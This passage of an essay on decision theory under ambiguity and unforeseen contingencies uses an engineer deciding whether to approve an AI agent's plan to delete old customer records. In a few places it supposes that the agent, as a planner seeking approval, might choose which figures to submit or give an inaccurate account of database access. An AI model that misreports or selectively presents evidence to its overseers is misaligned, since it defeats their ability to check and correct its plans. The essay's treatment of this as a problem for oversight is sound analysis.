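value = −*k* log E_q[ exp(−*u*/*k*) ]

Suppose *e* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.8 in her reference model. Deletion yields 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. The archive yields 8 with probability 0.99, −5 with probability 0.008 and −100 with probability 0.002. The last two columns of the table show the probability of the −100 outcome after the opponent distorts the model.

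| *k* | Delete | Archive | Chance of −100, delete | Chance of −100, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no distortion | 8.9 | 7.7 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 70 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| 20 | −14.7 | 0.6 | 71% | 31% |

Deletion scores higher when *k* is 100, the plans tie near 70, and the archive scores far higher at 20. In the bottom row, the opponent raises the chance of error from 1% to 71%, which lowers deletion's expected value to about −68. The penalty for this distortion adds back about 54, so deletion's final value is −14.7.

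An outcome's weight grows exponentially with its loss because the opponent's marginal penalty is logarithmic. Each additional loss of *k* units multiplies the weight by about 2.7. With *k* at 20, the outcome −100 is 110 units worse than 10, so its probability grows about 245 times relative to that of the good outcome. With *k* at 100, the factor is only 3. A moderate loss matters little in either case. An archived batch that someone restores in time yields −5, and even with *k* at 20 its probability less than doubles relative to that of the archive's good outcome of 8. Nearly all of the archive's remaining weakness therefore comes from errors that nobody notices, so the rule in effect distorts *d* as well as *e*.

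This exponential weighting depends on using relative entropy as the distance. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider the Gini index, which is based on squared differences. For plans such as these, it turns the rule into the mean minus the variance divided by 2*k*. With *k* at 20, the opponent would raise the chance of error under deletion from 1% to only about 6%, and the archive would lead by 7.1 to 5.9. The two plans would tie with *k* near 39 instead of 70. The two distances almost coincide for small distortions, so *k* has roughly the same meaning in both. Yet an engineer with *k* at 50 would archive the records under relative entropy and delete them under the Gini index. She is unlikely to have a strong view about which distance is right, which is a reason not to rely on the multiplier rule when the plans are close.

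The multiplier formula also describes someone who trusts the reference model completely but is strongly averse to risk. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* distinguishes *risk aversion*, a dislike of risks with known probabilities, from *uncertainty aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) connects the rule's parameters to observable choices, so researchers could measure them. The two attitudes may lead to the same decision on a single approval, but they call for different remedies. Testing the agent's past forecasts may reassure an engineer who distrusts the model, but it won't help one who accepts the 1% estimate and cannot bear the loss.

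The rule gives no protection against an outcome to which the reference model assigns zero probability. Relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives such an outcome a positive probability, so the opponent can never choose one. If the agent forecasts that nobody will ever need the records and the engineer adopts this as her reference model, with *e* at exactly 0, deletion is worth 10 and the archive 8 for every value of *k*, so the rule favors deletion however fearful she is. She should therefore add some positive chance of error to any forecast a planner states as certain before using it as the reference model.

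### When every model in the set may be wrong

Maxmin allows for several models but assumes that one of them is right. The multiplier rule allows for error in the model but starts from only one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine the two. They call the models that the decision maker has reasons for, such as scientific theory or past data, *structured models*. In the storage example these are the private-customer model and the business-customer model. All other probability distributions are *unstructured models*. Nobody proposes them as accounts of how customers behave, and they serve only to test what would happen if the structured models were wrong. The criterion is

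value = the minimum over all *p* of { E_p[*u*] + the minimum over *q* in *Q* of penalty(*p*, *q*) }

where *Q* is the set of structured models. The penalty is zero if *p* is itself a structured model, and otherwise depends on how far *p* is from the nearest one. The authors describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around the set. If the penalty is *k* times the relative entropy, the engineer can calculate the multiplier value of a plan for each structured model and take the lowest.

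Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty for leaving the set is infinite. Someone using it behaves as if only the structured models and, at most, mixtures of them were possible. Suppose the engineer's models have values of *e* from 0 to 0.02. Deletion has a higher expected value under every one of them, so its worst case must also be better, and maxmin selects it by 7.8 to 7.4. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a person *misspecification neutral* if she always follows her models when they all rank two plans the same way. They prove that, within their framework, a person is misspecification neutral exactly when she uses maxmin over *Q*.

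This agreement among her models could mislead her if, as in the earlier example, none of them properly accounted for a product recall, because their estimates that *e* is at most 2% would then be no evidence about recalls. With *k* at 100, deletion scores 6.1 and the archive 7.0 under the combined criterion, so the engineer keeps the records even though deletion scores higher under every structured model.

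She could try to get the same protection from maxmin by adding more models to the set, but she would have to decide where to stop. If she admitted every distribution over the three outcomes in the example, the worst one would make −100 certain for both plans, and the rule would not favour either. The penalised criterion lets her include remote models without taking them as seriously as the ones she has evidence for.

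When the structured models themselves cover a wide range, the fear of misspecification adds to the effect of ambiguity. For values of *e* from 0 to 0.1, the results are:

| Rule | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | −1.0 | 4.8 |
| Combined criterion, *k* = 100 | −8.3 | 3.1 |
| Combined criterion, *k* = 20 | −54.7 | −26.0 |

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion by giving the decision maker two preferences. The first ranks one plan above another only if the ranking holds for each structured model, even after allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong. She can defend such a ranking to others, but it often leaves plans unranked. The second preference determines what she chooses, so it must always produce a choice. An assumption of *caution* links the two, requiring her to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain plan unless the first preference supports the plan.

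This distinction is useful to an approver because she usually owes the planner an explanation. When *e* runs from 0 to 0.02 and *k* is 100, the engineer can't show that the archive is better under every structured model, because deletion is better if *e* is 0. She can only say that she had to decide and chose to be careful. Someone who rejects caution as a principle could accept all her models and still disagree. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also present a more general criterion that need not focus on the least favourable structured model, and that includes a Bayesian version in which the decision maker weights the models.

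### Sensitivity rather than reversibility

These formulas use only the outcomes' utilities and the probabilities that one or more models give them, with no term for reversibility. Archiving does well because its expected value depends less on which model is true. Each additional percentage point of *e* lowers expected value by 1.1 units if the company deletes the records and by 0.32 if it archives them. Ellsberg observed that his rule favours actions whose expected value is relatively insensitive to the choice of distribution, and Klibanoff and colleagues describe ambiguity-averse people as preferring acts that are more robust to variation in the probabilities.

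The archive loses this robustness if nobody notices errors in time. With *d* at 0, each percentage point of *e* would lower the archive's value by 1.08 units, almost as much as it lowers deletion's. Maxmin with *e* up to 0.1 would then favour deletion, whose worst case is −1, compared with −2.8 for the archive. The archive would win under that rule only if someone noticed more than about 19% of errors before the deadline.

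A permanent plan can also be robust. Suppose the company could post every customer a copy of her own records and then delete the originals, a plan that nobody could undo. Suppose also that it yielded 6 if the forecast was right and 3 if it was wrong, because the people who needed the records would still have them. Its worst expected value for *e* up to 0.1 would be 5.7, compared with 4.8 for the archive, so maxmin would select it. With the reference model at *e* = 0.01 and *k* at 20, the multiplier rule would give it a much larger advantage, 6.0 to 0.6.

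Refusing both of the agent's plans may be even more robust. If the company keeps storing the records, it saves nothing, and the result in the example is 0 whether or not anyone needs them. Under the multiplier rule with *e* at 0.01, refusal is better than the archive once *k* falls slightly below 20. Under the combined criterion with *e* up to 0.1, refusal is already better when *k* is 20, where both plans have large negative values. Moderate distrust of the forecast therefore favours the archive over deletion, but strong distrust favours refusing both plans.

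Ellsberg noticed that his own rule often favours the status quo, because people usually know the risks of what they already do better than the risks of something new. He added that they may be deceiving themselves by ignoring some hidden danger in the familiar course. The 0 for refusal depends on the same kind of confidence. It is right only if old customer records can sit in a live database for years without anyone stealing them, and the engineer has no better evidence for that than for the agent's forecast.

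## Whether aversion to ambiguity is rational

Several of the rules for distrusting a model make the engineer more cautious than her own estimates would. In one example, deleting the records had the higher expected value by her own weights, but moderate ambiguity aversion led her to archive them instead. A planner who wanted the deletion approved could ask whether her aversion was a good reason to archive them or just nervousness. Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, reports that philosophers and economists disagree about whether a rational person may be averse to ambiguity at all.

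### The case for caution

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a public talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who doesn't know either word, or even which discipline they come from, has to say how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. Trying to be neutral doesn't settle the answer, because treating the claim as equally likely to be true or false gives 50%, while giving equal chances to the four ways the two classes could be related gives a different figure. Any number would be consistent, but it seems irrational to pick one arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability.

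The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. The axioms require only that these preferences be consistent with one another. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless, and so never learns otherwise, can satisfy them all. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that rationality also requires beliefs to have some basis in evidence, and that this requirement can conflict with consistency.

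Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine would prevent deaths from one virus but might cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. She will probably have to face bereaved parents whatever she decides, and she could hardly defend her decision to them with probabilities she had made up. She could follow a default, such as common medical practice, or use a cautious rule, such as maxmin. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither is perfectly rational, because defaults favour the status quo and maxmin violates one of Savage's axioms. They think such cases may have no perfectly rational choice. An engineer with two models and no basis for weighting them has the same problem, with less at stake.

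### What happens when she learns something

The best-known attack on the view that aversion to ambiguity is rational is *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a working paper by Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), which they published a year later as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after someone analysed it for her without giving her new information. They argue that aversion to ambiguity may pass this test for a single bet but fails it when she learns something between choices.

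Their urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10. If a player considers every mixture possible, maxmin values the bets as follows:

| Bet | Worst expected value |
|---|---|
| Black | 3.3 |
| Red | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.3 |
| Red or yellow | 6.7 |

Suppose she already holds a ticket that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. She will learn whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bet on red or black. Beforehand she plans to bet on red, because that bet and her ticket together cover exactly 80 balls. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is between a third and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds. Under maxmin she now prefers black, so she changes her mind, as she could have predicted.

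A player who doesn't foresee this can end up with a *dominated* result, one that is worse than an available alternative whatever the colour of the ball. Suppose she can either take the bet on black or yellow for free or pay 1 for a yellow ticket that lets her choose between red and black after the news. She pays, intending to choose red, but then chooses black, so she has paid 1 for a bet she could have had for free.

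If she does foresee it, she will refuse free information. Suppose she can choose between red and black either before or after the news, with the same payoffs. Choosing before gives her the bet on red or yellow, worth 6.7, while choosing after would give her the bet on black or yellow, worth 3.3. She would therefore pay up to 3.3 to avoid hearing the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this particularly odd in someone who originally complained that she lacked reliable information.

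She could also stick to her first plan whatever she hears, but then she lets sunk costs affect her choice. Suppose she has no yellow ticket and can buy one for 3 before the news. Buying it and planning to bet on red is worth 3.7, which beats the 3.3 from not buying it and betting on black. So she buys the ticket, hears that the ball isn't yellow, and bets on red. If the ticket had cost 4, she would have gone without it and bet on black. The news and the prize for the right colour are the same in both cases, so she bets differently only because she has bought a ticket that is now worthless.

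Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people who avoid the unknown urn are misapplying a sensible habit. They accept that wariness of bets is rational in ordinary life, because whoever offers one may have rigged the odds. An approver may well face odds that someone else has influenced, because a planner who wants approval can choose which figures to submit.

People differ in how they choose when probabilities are unknown, and their choices don't settle whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three outcomes, two of them with unknown probabilities. They found mild ambiguity aversion on average. A model that allows for this aversion fitted the choices of 43% of the subjects better, while one that treats the three outcomes as equally likely fitted those of 45% better.

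### The money pump

A *money pump* is a series of choices in which someone gives up something she could have kept for free and gains nothing in return. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*), Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that anyone sensitive to ambiguity is vulnerable to a money pump under very general conditions. They assume no particular decision rule, so their argument also applies to theories that nobody has devised yet.

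Let H be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be a proposition that is hard to assess, such as "extraterrestrial life exists". All the bets have the same prize.

1. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet on H to a bet on U. She also prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.
2. She is about to learn whether H and U have the same truth value, that is, whether they are both true or both false.
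3. If they have the same truth value, a bet on H and a bet on U win in exactly the same circumstances, so she no longer prefers either. The same goes for the two bets against.
4. If their truth values differ, a bet on H wins exactly when a bet against U does, and a bet on U wins exactly when a bet against H does.
5. Consider how she would then rank the bets on H and on U. If she would find the bet on U at least as good, her original preference for betting on H disappears whatever she learns. If she would prefer the bet on H, then by step 4 she would also prefer the bet against U to the bet against H. In that case her original preference for betting against H disappears whatever she learns.

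So she knows that, whatever the news is, it will remove one of the two preferences that made her ambiguity-averse. Call the bet she prefers now X and the alternative Y. Suppose she holds X, which carries a $1 charge. She can pay a second dollar to keep X and skip the news, or she can hear the news and then either keep X with its $1 charge or exchange it for Y with no charge. Assume the charges are small enough that she now prefers X minus $2 to Y.

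After the news she will find Y at least as good as X, and therefore better than X minus $1, so she will make the exchange. She foresees that declining to pay the second dollar would leave her with Y, so she pays it and ends up with X minus $2. She could have had X minus $1 by turning down every offer.

The argument assumes that her preferences are *complete*, so that she either prefers one of any two bets or finds them equally good, and *transitive*, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Both must still hold after she learns something. It also assumes *Learning Elimination*: once she has ruled out a possibility, what the bets would have paid in it no longer affects how she ranks them. For example, if she learns that the winning lottery number is 5 or 18, she only needs to compare what her tickets pay on those two numbers. Finally, it assumes that her preferences among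 outcomes stay the same, that a small enough charge never reverses a preference, and that she takes her own later choices into account. A variant of the pump works on people who don't look ahead.

A defender could reject completeness. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study preferences that are only partly complete and transitive, because people find it hard to predict ambiguous events accurately. This helps an approver less than a theorist, because the approver must approve or refuse the plan even if she can't rank it. Elga and Gustafsson note that Gustafsson has argued elsewhere that incomplete preferences also lead to money pumps. Transitivity is harder to give up. Even the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, a leading defender of ambiguity aversion, treats it as a minimum condition of rationality. The most promising assumptions to reject are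 therefore Learning Elimination and the one about how the approver handles her later choices.

### Two out of three

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that these results reflect a trade-off already familiar to specialists. A theorist might want three things:

- to allow every attitude to ambiguity;
- *consequentialism*, under which a later choice depends only on what can still happen;
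- *dynamic consistency*, under which a person later carries out the plan she first judged best.

A theory can have any two of these in full, but not all three, and each of the main replies gives up a different one.

Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. His decision maker predicts her later choices and picks the best plan that she will actually follow. On this view, someone who pays to avoid information does so to commit herself to a plan, not because she dislikes information. The information would lead her to make a choice that she now thinks is bad. If she could bind herself to any plan, information could never hurt her, because she could always commit to ignoring it.

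He shows this by changing the urn example so that her choice of bet also determines what she wins if the ball is yellow. Without the news, her best bet is worth 3.3. With the news, she could plan to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow and collect 10 if it is. That plan is worth 6.7, so the news is worth 3.3 to her if she can commit to the plan. If she can't, she will switch to black after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, and the news is worth nothing.

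Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated this reply. They see nothing irrational in a smoker who throws away his cigarettes, because he can't argue himself out of a craving. In their view, though, a person can change how she handles uncertainty if she dislikes where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that we should consider only preferences that have already survived such reflection, and that calling the remaining ones irrational just expresses a taste for dynamic consistency. This also partly answers the money pump. By her initial preferences, the second dollar buys her something, because otherwise she would end up with Y. But nobody is forcing her to make the exchange. She is paying for protection against her later judgement, and her defender needs to explain why she can't simply keep X.

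Philosophers who favour *resolute choice* think that she can, by making a plan and carrying it out even if she would now choose differently. The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff get a similar result by giving up consequentialism. Under their approach, she discards whichever models would make her abandon the plan. In the sunk-cost example, a player who paid 3 for the yellow ticket would discard every model in which the chance of red was initially below one sixth. One who hadn't bought the ticket would keep them all, so the two players would hold different beliefs about the same ball after hearing the same news.

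Siniscalchi dislikes this too. In his example, a player knows that the ball isn't yellow, yet the prize she would have won on yellow determines whether she still regards the remaining bets as ambiguous. If ambiguity depends on the quality of the evidence, a lost prize shouldn't affect it. An approver can adopt the practical part of the idea without the change in beliefs. The company could write down in advance what it will do after each kind of report and let nobody reopen the question, though it would then sometimes have to follow a plan that the person in charge no longer thought best.

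The third approach restricts the set of models. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider require it to be *rectangular*: if one model in the set supplies the probabilities of the possible news and another supplies the probabilities given that news, their combination must also be in the set. A maxmin chooser with such a set never reverses her plan. The player's set of models for the urn is not rectangular. If there are no red balls, the chance of "not yellow" is a third. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of black given "not yellow" is also a third. Combining the two gives black a chance of one ninth, although the player knows that it is a third. To make her set rectangular, she would have to include models she knows are false.

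According to *The Price of Relearning* (2026), if a person also revises her set of models over time, rectangularity alone does not ensure that her initial plan agrees with her later choices for every possible set of payoffs. The successive sets must also fit together in a particular way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to the whole approach because they think a theory of rational choice should tell people what to do with any information they receive, not only the convenient kinds.

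### Whether a money pump proves irrationality

Elga and Gustafsson concede that their conclusion depends on a further inference from exploitability to irrationality. They note that this inference faces many objections and would need support from a proof that suitable preferences without ambiguity sensitivity are safe from money pumps.

Years earlier, Gilboa and colleagues raised a different doubt about an argument that used a similar proposition. In Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, a player draws from only one urn, so she never learns whether a draw from the other would have matched it. They call the event that the two draws match "contrived". Similarly, nobody is likely to tell the engineer whether a coin toss and the fate of her records have the same truth value. The money pump is therefore unlikely to arise in her work, but this doesn't answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's cases, which need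 only ordinary partial news such as "the ball isn't yellow".

Another criticism applies to people who avoid odds simply because they are unknown. Jabarian considers a doctor who must give a patient two doses, choosing a familiar medicine or an untried one for each. An urn represents each medicine, and a ball drawn from it with replacement represents each dose. The treatment works if the two balls match in colour. The familiar medicine's urn is known to be half black and half white, so two draws from it match with probability 50%. The untried medicine's urn has an unknown proportion *p* of black balls, so two draws from it match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 50%. With 80 black balls in 100, it is 68%. A doctor who avoided the unknown urn would never improve the patient's chances and would usually make them worse.

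Maxmin avoids this mistake because it compares results rather than how familiar the odds are. Nehring, replying to Al-Najjar and Weinstein in the same journal issue, proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than try to avoid ambiguity, and that it may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. On that view, robustness is a good reason for the engineer to archive the records instead of deleting them, but familiarity is not.

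### Letting the least plausible model decide

Some people who accept caution still reject maxmin, because it ignores how plausible each model is. Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, considers a central bank that knows only the possible ranges of two coefficients in its model of inflation. The worst case is always at the edge of those ranges. If the bank had to assign probabilities, it might consider the models at the edge extremely unlikely, yet under maxmin those models can determine its policy.

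The choice of models is sometimes less arbitrary. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, describes a hiker who is one mile from a straight road and has forgotten in which direction it lies. If he walks a mile and then follows a circle around his starting point, he may walk up to about 7.28 miles. The route with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.40 miles. Here the geometry fixes the set of possibilities, whereas the engineer has to decide where her range of error rates ends. Barlevy mentions one way to make such decisions less arbitrary: excluding models that past data easily reject.

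Suppose that the last 50 similar forecasts were all right, that the cases were independent, and that any failure would have been noticed. The engineer can then reject error rates above about 5.8% at the conventional 5% level, which rules out her 10% model. Maxmin still favours the archive, because 5.8% is above the break-even rate of 2.6%. She would need about 116 successes in a row before the rule favoured deletion. The rule would still use the least favourable model, but only from those that the evidence had not ruled out.

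The complaint is weaker against rules that weight the models or penalize them for their distance from a reference model. An engineer who accepts it could therefore switch to one of these rules and remain ambiguity-averse.

### What is at stake for reversible plans

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) traces another objection to ambiguity aversion to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Suppose someone bets on an urn in which 49 of the 100 balls win rather than on Ellsberg's urn, which holds two colours in unknown proportions. She accepts a 49% chance of winning, although she could have had 50% by tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on in the unknown urn. Greinecker and Kuzmics explain that, more generally, when the number of possible states is finite, any choice that no single probability distribution could justify does worse in every state than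 some randomised choice.

Archiving the records is not a choice of this kind, because it has the higher expected value for anyone who thinks that *e* is above 2.6%, so no coin toss between the two plans is better in every state. Someone who saw only that the engineer had archived the records could not tell whether she was averse to ambiguity or believed that 3% of such forecasts fail. Archiving also does not lead to a reversal later. If someone notices an error in time, the engineer has to decide whether to restore the records, and restoring them is better under every model, at −5 rather than −100. She could still face a problem when deciding whether to gather more evidence first.

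If the critics are right, the engineer must choose a single set of weights, however little evidence she has, and follow expected value. If her weights favour deletion, she should delete the records. In the example at the start of this section, archiving them out of caution would be about 0.5 units worse on average. If her weights favour archiving, no money pump gives her a reason to delete them. She can therefore still prefer reversible plans on expected-value grounds, but not out of additional caution.

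If the defenders are right, she may also archive the records when her weights narrowly favour deletion. But as Jabarian notes, some leading theorists who accept ambiguity aversion consider it permissible but not obligatory. On their view, she could defend her own caution but could not call a colleague irrational for approving the deletion.

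## Consequences that nobody has listed

Both sides in the dispute over ambiguity aversion assume that the engineer can list everything that could happen and lacks only the probabilities. But the engineer's list omits any consequences involving the forgotten fraud-detection program, and neither better probabilities nor maxmin can add them.

### Why a new probability does not fill the gap

The engineer never thought of the fraud program, which is different from giving it a probability of zero that she ought to raise. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) explain the difference in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*. Suppose a colleague remarks that some forgotten program may or may not be reading the records. If the engineer had considered this and ruled it out, she would learn nothing from the remark. If she had never thought of it, she would probably go and check. The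 same difference appears in contracts. People often prefer short ones because the near future is easier to foresee, but someone who gave zero probability to everything he had left out would see no harm in leaving it out, so he would not see this advantage in a short contract.

The engineer could add an entry called "something else" to her list and give it 5%. To calculate an expected value, though, she also needs a result for each plan under that entry, and the label doesn't supply one. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a man who can buy an umbrella, save his money or invest it in Haiti:

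| Choice | Rain and revolution | Rain only | Revolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Save the money | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

He considers only whether it will rain. That is enough to value the umbrella and the savings, but not the investment, which could pay 10 or −100 whether or not it rains. If he assumes that Haiti will stay as it is, he will value the investment at 10 and make it.

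*Coping with ignorance* (Ghirardato 2001) considers a person who knows that her picture of the problem is too coarse. As Dekel and colleagues describe it, she attaches a set of possible results to each event she can name, and values the set as a weighted average of its worst and best members. If the chance of rain is 50%, the umbrella is worth 5.5 and the investment 10 − 110*w*, where *w* is the weight on the worst result, so she should buy the umbrella if *w* is above about 4%. But this works only if her set already includes −100, and the engineer who has never heard of the fraud program would have to make that number up.

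The engineer would not need to know what might cause a loss if she knew how likely each outcome was. A commuter can choose a route without listing possible roadworks and ambulances if he has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Similarly, *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that people who cannot describe future events in a contract need not lose anything by it, provided they can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs. If the company knew that one such deletion in fifty led to a loss of about 100, the engineer could use that figure without learning about the program. The decision is difficult when she has no such statistics.

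### Learning from past surprises

Even then, she may have good reason to expect surprises. *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) begins with the awkward result that nobody in its formal framework can believe there is something she is unaware of. A person in this framework believes whatever is true in every course of events she considers possible. The engineer considers no course of events in which a fraud program reads the records, and she is aware of everything in the ones she does consider. "There is something I have not thought of" is therefore false in all of them, so she believes it is false. Some other formal treatments of awareness avoid this result.

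People suspect gaps in what they know. Grant and Quiggin conclude that this suspicion must come by induction, from outside the person's model. In their account, history supports a proposition if the person believes it was true at some time in the past and does not believe it was ever false. Each past surprise showed the engineer that she had been missing something.

She can also infer from other people's oversights that she may have missed something herself. Grant and Quiggin consider the sale of a firm whose buyer knows about a possible innovation but has not thought of a possible lawsuit, while the owner knows about the lawsuit but has not thought of the innovation. Each expects to profit at the other's expense. But each also sees that the other has overlooked something, and by symmetry should suspect that he has too. If either acts on that suspicion, there is no sale. Likewise, an engineer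 who notices that the agent has overlooked one program has some reason to think that both of them have overlooked another.

One past surprise is enough to provide this kind of support, and no experience could count against it, because nobody can discover that she had thought of everything. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that this reasoning could be paralysing if taken to an extreme. Their remedy, the *small world principle*, is that a person should treat her list as complete when the rest of the problem is simple enough, and use experience to decide how simple that is. For example, if she has always heard of relevant possibilities at least five steps before they mattered, she can trust her list for a plan that will be over in five steps. The engineer might reasonably trust her list when deleting temporary files that one program created an hour ago, but she has much less reason to trust it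 when deleting seven-year-old records that any program in the company could be reading.

### The strong rule

*Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, working paper 2012, journal version 2013) applies this reasoning to approval decisions. Grant and Quiggin distinguish the *full game*, which contains everything that could happen, from the *perceived game*, which contains only what the decision maker is aware of. In their example, she must approve or reject a project that brings a benefit but may cause low or high damage, and she has thought only of the low damage. Before deciding, she can pay for a study that will reveal the more serious hazard if it exists.

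Suppose the benefit is 12 and the study costs 2. There is a 10% chance of damage, which would cost 20 in the ordinary case but 500 if the hazard is present. The chance that it is present is 25%. Measured against rejecting the project at once, her main courses of action have these expected values:

| Course of action | Perceived game | Full game |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 10 | −2 |
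| Study, then approve unless it reveals the hazard | 8 | 5.5 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |

If she maximises expected value in the perceived game, she approves the project without a study. The study looks like a waste of 2 because she cannot imagine a result that would change her mind.

Grant and Quiggin's first alternative requires a *secure option*, one whose result does not depend on anything missing from her list. Here, the secure option is immediate rejection. A strategy is *subject to unfavourable surprises* if past experience supports the belief that some event she has not considered would make it turn out worse than the secure option. Under the strong rule, she should exclude every such strategy when a secure option exists.

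She cannot tell from within the perceived game whether this rule is good for her, so Grant and Quiggin evaluate it as an observer who knows the full game would. They call one rule *ecologically rational* relative to another if its expected value in the full game is at least as high. The term comes from Goldstein and Gigerenzer, who discuss the rule of guessing that the larger of two cities is the one you have heard of. That rule works if people mention large cities more often, whether or not the person guessing knows this. It follows from the definitions that the strong rule is ecologically rational relative to maximising perceived value if the plan that looks best in the perceived game has a negative expected value in the full one. This condition holds here, since rejection yields 0 and approval yields −2.

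But the strong rule also excludes the study. If the study reveals the hazard, she will reject the project and will have spent 2 for nothing, which is worse than rejecting it at the start. A study costing 0.01 would fail the same test. She therefore gets 0 when she could have had 5.5. Grant and Quiggin find it somewhat perverse that a principle meant for poorly understood decisions stops people from trying to understand them. The naive approver also skips the study, but approves the project.

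### Adding a fallback option

Their modified rule admits a strategy that is subject to unfavourable surprises if it can include a *fallback option*, a way out, prepared in advance, that limits the loss. Let *V* be the plan's expected value in the perceived game without the fallback, *c*ₙ the cost of having the fallback if there is no surprise, and *c*ₛ an upper limit on the expected loss if there is one, measured against the secure option. The arrangement counts as a fallback option only if

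*V* − *c*ₙ > *c*ₛ

In other words, she must stand to gain more without a surprise than she would lose with one.

Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified rule does better than the strong one if a bad surprise is less likely than not. Let π be the chance of a bad surprise. In the full game, the plan with its fallback is worth at least

(1 − π)(*V* − *c*ₙ) − π*c*ₛ

This falls as π rises. When π is one half, it equals half of *V* − *c*ₙ − *c*ₛ, which is positive by the definition of a fallback option, so it is also positive for every smaller π. The strong rule selects the secure option, which is worth 0, so the modified rule does better. The proof assumes that the perceived value is correct when there is no surprise.

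One half is a safe limit rather than the exact one. The plan pays whenever π is below (*V* − *c*ₙ)/(*V* − *c*ₙ + *c*ₛ). In the storage example, deletion has a perceived value of 10 and the secure option is to refuse both plans. The archive costs 2 if nothing goes wrong and limits the loss to 5 after a surprise, provided that someone notices in time. Its value is then

8(1 − π) − 5π = 8 − 13π

which is positive when π is below 8/13, or about 62%. An engineer who knows only that bad surprises are less common than not can therefore prefer the archive to refusal.

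If there is only an 80% chance that someone notices a surprise within the 90 days, the expected loss after a surprise is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. This is more than 8, so the archive no longer qualifies as a fallback option, and it beats refusal only if π is below 25%. To qualify, it would need that chance to be at least 97%, which seems optimistic for a fraud program that fails silently. A study that reliably finds the hazard is a better fallback in this respect, because she can lose only what she paid for it. In the project example, the study would be worth having as long as the chance of the hazard was below 80%.

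The engineer doesn't know π, and Grant and Quiggin accept that this kind of induction does not give her a well-defined probability. She therefore has to adopt the modified rule without being able to calculate its value. They suggest that surprises are, in a sense, unlikely by definition. That is weak support when someone is changing an old system that nobody fully understands, because something may be more likely to go wrong than not.

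### The proponent and the regulator

So far the same person has paid for the study, received the benefit and suffered the damage. Grant and Quiggin also consider a case in which a proponent decides whether to carry out the study, pays for it and receives the benefit, while other people suffer any damage. A regulator, who wants the best total result for everyone, decides whether to approve the project.

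With the figures above, suppose first that the regulator suspects nothing and approves any project unless a study has revealed the hazard. The proponent gets 12 if he skips the study. If he carries it out, there is a 25% chance that it reveals the hazard and the regulator rejects the project, so he can expect 0.75 × 12 − 2 = 7. He skips it even if he suspects a hazard, because the study can only give the regulator a reason to reject the project. The total for society is then −2.

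Now suppose the regulator follows either of the two precautionary rules and rejects every project that comes without a study. The proponent gets 0 without a study and expects 7 with one, so he does the study, and the total rises to 5.5. He has a stronger incentive than a single decision maker, who would expect only 5.5, because he does not bear the ordinary damage. If he doesn't anticipate the regulator's policy, he will submit the project without a study and the regulator will reject it. If he applies the strong rule to his own spending, he will refuse to risk the 2 on a study and will abandon the project.

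This gives a reason, largely unrelated to attitudes to risk, for one part of the precautionary principle. The 1998 Wingspread statement, which Grant and Quiggin take as a representative version of the principle, places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. In their model the burden belongs there because the proponent is best placed to look for a hazard and would otherwise profit from not looking.

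The model also assumes that the regulator sees whatever the study finds, but a real proponent might choose who conducts the study or leave something out of the summary. An engineer who adopted the policy could reject any deletion request that lacked a list of the programs that had read the records in the past year. However, she should take that list from the database's access logs, not from the agent's account of them.

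### Paying to keep options open

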